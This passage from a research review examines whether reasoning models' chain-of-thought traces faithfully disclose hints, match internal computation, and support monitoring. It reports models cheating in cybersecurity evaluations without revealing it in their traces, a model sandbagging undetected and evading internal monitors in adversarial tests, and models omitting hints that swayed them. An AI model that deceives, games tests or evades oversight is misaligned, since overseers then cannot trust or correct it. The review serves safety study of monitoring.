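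The scores are more useful for comparing models trained in different ways. For the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo, the faithfulness score fell from 60% after supervised fine-tuning to 46% after reinforcement learning was added. For Olmo 3, another small model, it fell from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards depend on the format and the final answer, so a model gains nothing by explaining a change of position. Scores were lowest for code and mathematics, where a model must remove an error to reach a working answer, and highest for legal questions, where it can defend more than one position.

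### Answers settled before the trace ends

A model may reach its answer early and keep writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open reasoning models. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's hidden states. They cut the trace and forced the model to answer. They also asked a second language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

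On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader could have identified the answer from the text. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning. They measured it by how much faster accuracy rose over the course of the trace when the answer was predicted from the hidden states rather than from the text. A value near zero means that both rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but didn't close.

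The word "performative" suggests pretense, which these measurements can't establish. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still work through it to check. A forced answer shows only what the model can produce when it has to stop, which may not be an answer it was committed to. But the extra text was rarely necessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident, they cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

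Some of the apparent hesitation was genuine. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in traces where the probe's predictions also shifted a great deal. It was less clear whether they occurred at the same moment as the shifts within a trace.

Early commitment may also be associated with worse reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, made the model answer at each one, and recorded how often those answers matched its final answer. They classified a trace as progressive if agreement rose steadily and as prematurely confident if agreement was high from the start. A separate model then searched the traces for logical flaws.

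On CSQA, a test of common sense, prematurely confident traces averaged 0.47 flaws and progressive ones 0.17. On GPQA, the averages were 2.78 and 2.50, a much smaller proportional difference. Not all the examples of flaws are convincing. In one, the model had to choose which idea a man named James might not like. It wrote that he would likely favor "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but an idea that James favors would be a poor answer to that question.

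In a training experiment by Gai and colleagues, some models learning an arithmetic puzzle stopped writing steps and gave only the final equation. When told to write out its thinking, one of these models produced 169 flaws over 100 problems and solved 59% of them. A model that had kept writing steps throughout training produced 2 flaws and solved 98%. The steps written on request by the model that had learned to work without them were a poor guide to how it solved the problems.

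Gai and colleagues also report that premature confidence increases with difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found less of it on harder questions. But Boppana and colleagues gave easy and hard questions to the same finished models, while Gai and colleagues mainly studied what models learn from training on hard problems, where good step-by-step solutions are so rare at first that reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. Gai and colleagues' measure may also contribute to the difference in results. In the training experiments it tracks agreement with the correct answer, so a model that never finds that answer also produces a flat curve.

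They then rewarded models for becoming confident gradually, which raised accuracy on hard versions of the puzzle by 42 percentage points and reduced flawed reasoning. *CRoS* warns that truncation-based rewards can teach a model to withhold information, but these results suggest this doesn't always happen, at least when the reward for correct answers remains strong.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

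Even if an answer depends on the trace as a whole, most individual steps may contribute little. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the contribution of each step by restarting the model 50 times before it and 50 times after it. Let V be the share of restarts that end in the original answer. The importance of a step is then

A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

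In a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first sentence, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", left V unchanged. The second, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", led the model to find a wrong sign and raised V from about 0.52 to about 0.94, so its importance was 0.42. The sentences look similar, and we can tell which one mattered only from the restarts.

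Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed V by more than 0.1 in either direction. Such steps were fairly rare, especially on easy problems. They then asked language models to identify these steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but remained far below it when the answer was right.

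A step can have zero importance by this measure even if the answer depends on it. Suppose the model always writes "Ana paid the fee" at a certain point. Restarting just before that sentence reproduces it every time, so V is the same before and after it. But changing the sentence to "Ana did not pay the fee" might change the answer. Corrupting a step tests whether later text relies on it, which restarting can miss because it only measures what the step adds to what the model would have written anyway.

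The restarts also show where better performance comes from. Du and colleagues worked with small versions of Qwen3, which can reason with or without a long trace. In the smallest version, turning on the long trace raised the share of responses that were already likely at the first step to end correctly from 24% to 61%. A high V at the start means that the model will probably succeed if it writes a trace, and it may need nearly all of that trace to do so. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began.

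### Whether a long calculation has to use its trace

Experiments on particular models can't show that a trace will always matter. A more general argument, based on the limited depth of a transformer, tries to:

1. The task needs more steps in sequence than the model can carry out in one forward pass.
2. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a written token.
3. The model solves the task reliably.

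So the model must be using the contents of its trace to carry results forward.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) turns this into a theorem about tasks that are as sequential as possible. Suppose the model writes its trace, and we replace it with text that a shallow procedure generates from the question alone. The model then has a fixed number of rounds of computation, however long the original trace was, and its accuracy drops to the best that such a short computation can achieve. This holds however the developer trained the model, because training can only affect what the model writes in its trace. For the puzzle with five cups and a thousand shuffles, accuracy should drop to about that of guessing.

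The premise about the task is the hardest one to check. A question that is hard for people may require many facts but few dependent steps. Even if a task is sequential in general, the questions in a test may have shortcuts, or the model may remember the answer. The permit question needs only two inferences, which easily fit into one forward pass, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Filler tokens have made this premise harder to satisfy. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and a colleague trained small transformers to solve two difficult problems by writing only dots before the answer, though the models needed specially designed training. Large models have since gained some of this ability without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes an experiment by Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro answered questions that required linking three facts. When 300 counting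 tokens preceded the answer, accuracy rose from 18% to 34%. Lanham and colleagues' finding that filler doesn't help therefore no longer holds for the strongest models.

However, filler can't carry a result from one step to the next. It lets a model do more tasks without a meaningful trace, but the argument still holds for long sequential tasks.

Recurrent designs are a more serious challenge to the argument. A fixed number of loops acts like extra layers, so the argument still holds, but only for longer calculations. If a developer can raise the number of loops later, a task that once required a trace may stop requiring one. With continuous thoughts, the premise about written tokens is false because the hidden state becomes the next input. A model like Coconut could carry a calculation through a thousand hidden steps, and the argument would imply nothing about any text it also wrote.

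### When the answer depends on the text but not on its meaning

The argument shows at most that a trace carries information, not that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. In Li and colleagues' proof, traces of zeros and ones carry every intermediate result, and tokens from an invented vocabulary could do the same.

Ordinary English could do the same. A model that has to work out whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones could write one sentence about Ana for each item, choosing "Ana has paid the fee" when the count so far is odd and "Ana paid the fee" when it is even. Every sentence might be true, and the answer would depend completely on the trace. Truncation and corruption tests would both confirm this dependence, although the sentences have nothing to do with the problem.

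Paraphrasing would expose this code by mixing up the two forms of the verb. Lanham and colleagues ran paraphrase tests, as did Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, and neither found any sign of such a code on the tasks they used. A code based on something that a paraphrase preserves, such as the order of topics, could still work after paraphrasing.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to more than the meaning of their traces. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own traces in seven ways and let the models resume. Changes of style, like errors of content, could make it harder for a model to recover. This doesn't require a hidden code in the trace, since unfamiliar phrasing may just lead the model to produce a different kind of text. Either way, an answer can change after an edit even when the edited sentence still makes the same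 claim.

Written steps can also be incomplete even when the answer depends on them. For example, a model could rely on every line of a long calculation while the steps omit the hint that led it to choose that calculation.

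## Disclosure: whether the steps name what changed the answer

In one of the permit traces, a colleague's remark changed the answer but did not appear in the trace. Researchers find such omissions by planting a remark and asking the same question with and without it.

### The hint test

A hint test usually has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
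3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate, although most papers call it a faithfulness rate.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. Adding a hint to each question changes 300 answers, 240 of them to the hinted option and 60 to one of the other two. If the traces for 96 of those 240 answers mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 96/240, or 40%.

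Some of those 240 answers would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run and any extra text in the prompt can change a close decision. The 60 answers that moved to an unhinted option average 30 per option, so about 30 of the moves to the hinted option were probably also due to chance. The hint didn't cause those moves, so there was no influence to disclose. Removing them from the total gives a disclosure rate of 96/210, or about 46%.

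The correction assumes that chance changes spread evenly over the options. But a model that favors two options about equally will mostly switch between those two, so if the hint points to its second choice, more of the moves to the hinted option will be due to chance. With 60 chance moves instead of 30, the rate would be 53%.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) warns that Anthropic's correction for guessing may not work in every case. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, avoided the problem by using difficult mathematics questions with whole-number answers. It kept only questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the right answer. A model that then answers such a question correctly has almost certainly used the clue.

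### Results from 2023 to 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they gave models biased prompts, such as ones in which a supposed expert suggested an answer. The models followed the bias on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard without mentioning it in their traces.

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the experiment by Turpin's team. If the question affected the answer only through the trace, cases with similar traces should get similar answers. The team compared cases that differed in the biasing feature and found that the answers differed although no trace mentioned the feature, so some of the feature's influence seems to have bypassed the trace. But this inference holds only if the traces are alike in every way that matters to the answer, and two traces can both omit the feature while supporting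 different options.

Reasoning models do better than the models of 2023. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models name such cues significantly more often than other models. The difference held for several kinds of cue and after accounting for false positives.

Disclosure rates had improved but were still low. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. According to *Lie to Me*, traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of room didn't explain the omissions. Training with outcome rewards raised disclosure a little and then stopped helping. When Chen's team trained models in a setting where exploiting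 a hint earned reward, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* extended the test in March 2026 to twelve open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. One hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and it rarely changed an answer. The other five added text:

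- **Consistency:** the model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
- **Sycophancy:** a Stanford professor believes this option is correct.
- **Metadata:** tags attached to the question contain an answer key.
- **Grader:** the automatic grader expects this option.
- **Unethical:** someone got this answer through unauthorized access to the answer key.

These five hints moved 10,276 answers. Three automatic classifiers then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. One searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". Another ran the same search and passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 read every trace and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. These are the percentages of traces that each classifier accepted:

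| Hint | Answers moved | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

(The published figures for the phrase search don't agree with one another. Weighted by the number of answers moved, its five rows average 81.9%, not 74.4%.)

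Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, according to the Sonnet judge, which *Lie to Me* uses as its main measure. Model size predicted very little. QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. *Lie to Me* concludes that training matters more than size, but the twelve models differ in data, design and training, so comparing them can't show which of these is responsible. The study also counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, without correcting for chance, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher.

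DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate in *Lie to Me* was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% Chen's team had measured. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. It also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the same model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 would therefore mean little without a description of the hints.

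### What counts as a mention

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared the three classifiers on the same traces. The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. Among the traces with that opinion, the search-plus-panel method accepted 883 that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted two that the search-plus-panel method rejected.

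A typical disputed trace might mention that a Stanford professor favors option B, then argue for B from the subject matter. The phrase search counts this trace because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't count it because the trace doesn't present the answer as depending on the professor. A reader who took the trace at face value would think the argument decided the answer, even though the trace names the factor that changed it. The looser phrase count is enough to measure whether the model noticed the hint, but measuring whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence requires Sonnet's stricter count.

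Young measures agreement between the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the professor hint, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of traces. One accepted 97.3% and the other 53.9%, so they would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance (0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the grader hint, kappa was 0.42.

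The rankings also changed: Qwen3.5-27B fell from first of the twelve models by the search-plus-panel method to seventh by Sonnet's verdicts, while OLMo 3.1 rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these changes. It also suggests that models are reluctant to admit deferring to an expert but more willing to discuss rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encouraged them to flag ethical violations. The Sonnet column fits this idea, but in the other two columns models acknowledge the professor hint most often.

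Nobody checked any of the three classifiers against human labels on these traces, so we can't tell which is most accurate. The large differences between models, such as the one between Seed-1.6-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, appear with all three classifiers. We can learn almost nothing from a ten-point difference between two studies that used different classifiers.

### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

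A user may read only the final answer and not the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and answers for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the extreme case. The words appeared in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. At the other end was Qwen3.5-27B, where the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

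*Lie to Me* interprets a similar gap as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. That goes beyond the evidence, because answers are usually much shorter than traces, so any given detail is less likely to appear in them, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. The trace figures may also be too high, since the search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons.

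The way developers train these models could plausibly explain this gap. Korbak and colleagues point out that training rewards and penalizes outputs directly but shapes traces mostly through their effect on the result. A trace may therefore contain things that a model has learned to leave out of its output. Young also proposes that the gap comes from training, not deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, someone who checks only the answer for outside influences will miss many that appear in the trace.

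### Omitted hints that act through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. In their view, a trace has to compress the model's computation, so it may leave something out and still accurately describe what it includes.

To test this, they separated two ways in which a hint could raise the probability of the hinted answer. Let p(prompt, trace) be that probability when the model receives a certain prompt and a certain trace. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the trace that the model wrote without it:

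direct effect = p(hinted, original) − p(original, original)

The indirect effect comes from removing the hint again but substituting the trace that the model wrote under its influence:

indirect effect = p(original, hinted) − p(original, original)

Suppose the probability starts at 0.10. It rises to 0.25 when the hint is added to the prompt but the original trace is kept, and to 0.60 when the original prompt is kept but the trace is replaced with the hinted one. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so most of the hint's influence went through the steps, even though none of them mentioned the hint.

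Among traces that didn't mention the professor hint, its indirect effect differed reliably from zero in every combination of three small models and three tests. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect in some combinations and smaller in others. The direct effect was generally larger when tags in the prompt revealed the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the only hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right options. With the tags, the traces of a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, instead lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

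These results support the objection that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it, but they are less informative about how. Traces often state their conclusion, and a model that receives a trace ending in "so the answer is B" may copy the B. The indirect effect would then be large even if the reasoning before that line had no influence on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and asked how often at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If n responses followed the hint and c of them mentioned it, the estimate is

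faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, one small model, Gemma 3, reached almost 90% at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out.

The figure is less impressive than it seems, because it can be high even when few responses mention the hint. If a model mentions the hint in only 16 of 128 responses, the formula gives about 90% for k = 16, but someone who reads one trace would find no mention of the hint seven times out of eight. For the tags and the black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose with k. Zaman and Srivastava regard this contrast as evidence that the measure distinguishes incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, but a very low chance of mentioning the hint in any one response would also keep the scores nearly flat.

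Their automatic judge was also weak. Only 36% of the traces it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found just 31% of the real mentions. When they repeated part of the analysis on traces that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions about other faithfulness tests still held.

Zaman and Srivastava's title is a reply to Barez and colleagues, but their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using traces for communication and monitoring, with further checks before anyone treats the traces as explanations. Zaman and Srivastava also recommend further checks, and they do not claim that all traces are faithful.

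It is fair to call the trace "incomplete", but that doesn't solve the reader's problem. If the colleague's remark leads the model to write a bad argument for "yes", that argument may really have produced the answer. A reader could find the flaw by checking the steps, since a valid argument from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer. But the reader wouldn't learn that the model would have argued for "no" without the remark.

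### A test without hints

Real prompts rarely contain planted hints such as a leaked answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X exceeds Y and, separately, whether Y exceeds X. With ties and ambiguous cases removed, exactly one of the two answers must be yes. A model that keeps answering no to both is responding to something besides the facts, perhaps a bias toward "no" on questions worded that way.

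One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents aren't meaningfully south of one another, and wrongly answered no. Each trace sounds reasonable on its own, but the two contradict each other.

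A single contradiction could be an accident, so the researchers sampled ten responses to each question and required three things before they counted a pair as unfaithful:

- Accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same kind, the model's answers lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose right answer goes against that leaning.

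In a larger sample for the river pair, the model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 responses and to the second in 126 of 200. The correct answers were no and yes, so it was right 99% of the time on the first question and 37% on the second, a difference of 62 points.

The dataset contained 4,834 pairs. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, on 0.04% (two pairs). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when the limit was raised to 64,000 tokens. It had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it made up reasons for yes or no.

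These low rates are compatible with Chen's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed only 25% of hints. The hint test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including the great majority in which no bias was strong enough to affect the answers. A rate of 0.04% therefore shows that this kind of bias rarely affected the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how often the model would disclose the bias when it did.

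The cause is also less certain than in a hint test, because nobody controlled it. Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, such as two different release dates for the same film, and its answer might then really follow from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think rationalization is more likely, because the changes of fact systematically favor the same answer and because hidden states partly reveal the leaning before the reasoning starts. They call this evidence preliminary. The contradictions are fairly robust. In a check with many more responses per question, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful, and letting models answer "N/A" reduced the rates for most models without removing the effect.

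They also found undisclosed shortcuts in mathematics. On hard problems, a model sometimes reached the right answer through a clearly illogical step and didn't mention the gap. When shown the same step in a separate conversation, the model classified it as illogical.

### Monitorability

A trace is monitorable if a reader, often a program, can use it to predict or detect the model's behavior. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor as an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious or harmful behavior. Disclosure depends only on whether the trace names a particular influence, while monitorability also depends on how much the monitor can infer from the rest of the text.

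METR's experiment with clues distinguished between disclosing a clue and showing the calculation. In METR's illustration, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7, and answers 23. The trace fails a strict test of disclosure because it misstates where the numbers came from. But it shows the whole calculation, and nobody would mistake it for a solution to the original problem.

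METR wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain statements to puzzles that models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that required writing, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. GPT-6 Astra's results on competition mathematics suggest that stronger models can do more without writing, so fewer of the clues would require it today.

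METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, each question and trace without the prompt or the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on simple clues that the solver often failed to mention. This was probably because the questions were too hard for the solver, so a right answer without a derivation stood out. On an easier question, a model can write a plausible argument for the hinted option, which makes its use of the clue harder to detect.

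METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. This prompt may have made models mention the clues unusually often.

Even a detector this good would need to be used carefully where misconduct is rare, because most of its alarms could be false. If one trace in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 such cases in 100,000 traces. It would also flag 3.8% of the other 99,900, or about 3,800 traces, so only about one flagged trace in 39 would have used a clue.

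Reading traces is still better than ignoring them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's trace do far better than monitors that see only its actions and final outputs, and that longer traces are easier to monitor. It describes most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

Tests of more recent models on realistic tasks are less encouraging. Researchers at AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, examined cheating in cybersecurity evaluations and found that models often did not reason about it in their traces. They concluded that reading traces is not enough on its own to detect cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's trace showed no sign of unauthorized actions in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 had no trace at all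 in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides for each action how much to write, if anything. When asked afterwards, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

Unlike hint tests, these have no second run to show what caused the behavior. The two figures also describe different problems. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote text that didn't reveal the cheating, while in most of Opus 4.7's cases there was no text to read.

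### Whether models can control their traces

A monitor is more useful if the model can't easily change what it writes in its trace. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities built CoT-Control to test this, which The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described in March 2026. Each of its more than 14,000 tasks combines an ordinary question with an instruction about the trace, such as a genetics question with an instruction not to write the word "chromosome". The score is the share of traces that comply.

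The Decoder reports that most models followed instructions about their reasoning traces less than 10% of the time, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% for instructions about the final output. It gives compliance rates for traces from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though press accounts disagree about the upper figure. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

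Control was greater in larger open-weight models and lower for longer traces and harder tasks. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced control by more than a factor of ten. The researchers don't know why scores are so low, and they didn't test whether training aimed at control would raise them. Low control doesn't guarantee high monitorability, because a model that can't follow instructions about its trace may still omit a hint unprompted.

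GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better at controlling its reasoning trace. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that it scored 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported 0.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that figure is for traces 10,000 characters long, so the three scores may not be comparable.

Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, which suggests that Astra's traces are less informative, not just shorter. Astra's architecture may have contributed to the decline, but nobody has established how much.

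OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to perform certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so it expects that any evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

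OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If those flags came from a monitor that reads traces, part of the drop could reflect misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects. OpenAI amended the system card six days after release to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

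## Faithfulness: whether the steps match the internal computation

In the last of the four permit traces, the model matched the question to a familiar kind of puzzle but wrote that it had applied two rules. Editing the text might never reveal this mismatch, because it is between the text and the hidden states. Researchers look for such mismatches by training probes to read a property from the hidden states, or by tracing which internal features produce an output.

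### Reading a property from hidden states

To build a probe for questions like the permit question, a researcher would run the model on many of them, save the hidden states at a chosen layer and token, and label each with the answer the model eventually gave. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the probe predicts the model's answers to new questions, the hidden states contain information about the answer.

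Boppana and colleagues found answers in hidden states long before they appeared in the text, but they needed a probe that also learns which tokens of the trace to weight most heavily. Linear probes performed near chance. A probe that finds no answer may therefore just be the wrong kind of probe.

On a question about the term "New World Order", a probe of DeepSeek-R1's hidden states gave one option a probability of over 90% before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. It switched at about the point in the trace where the difference between the versions came up, so in that case the text and the hidden states agreed.

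In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. Written hesitation is some evidence of uncertainty in the hidden states, but it also occurs where the probe detects none. It isn't clear whether the hesitation comes before or after a shift in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while in GPT-OSS the hesitation tended to come before it. Both patterns changed when the researchers varied the time window.

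Probes can also detect the influence of a hint that the trace omits. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, keeping only traces that did not mention the hint. A probe applied before the model began its trace predicted whether the hint would change the answer. It did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano, though a stronger model reading the trace might have matched it. The early probe may partly detect how unsure the model is, since an unsure model is easier to sway.

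Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. Accuracy was high at the start of the trace, near chance in the middle and high again near the end. For two of the models it was above 86% at the end, and it stayed high even when the model had not followed the hint, so the hidden states contained the hint even when it did not determine the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

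### Tracing which features produce an output

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single unit inside a model is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates part of each layer with a total of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6.

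For a given prompt, researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. They discard the weak connections and group related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

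They gave the model the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had made a two-step inference without writing the intermediate step, just as a model could answer the permit question without writing about the fee.

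Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns, which determine what a pass draws from earlier tokens, as given and does not explain them. Changing a feature can also put a model in a state it never encountered in training, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts an intervention as valid only if training covered the altered states.

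### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the result by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". The model combined these results and answered 95. Most people who add the same numbers on paper add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

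The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In one text, the model had to predict the year a journal published volume 36. The journal's volume numbers count the years since 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of some other calculation.

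The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process. Nothing in ordinary training makes the model's explanation match the way it adds.

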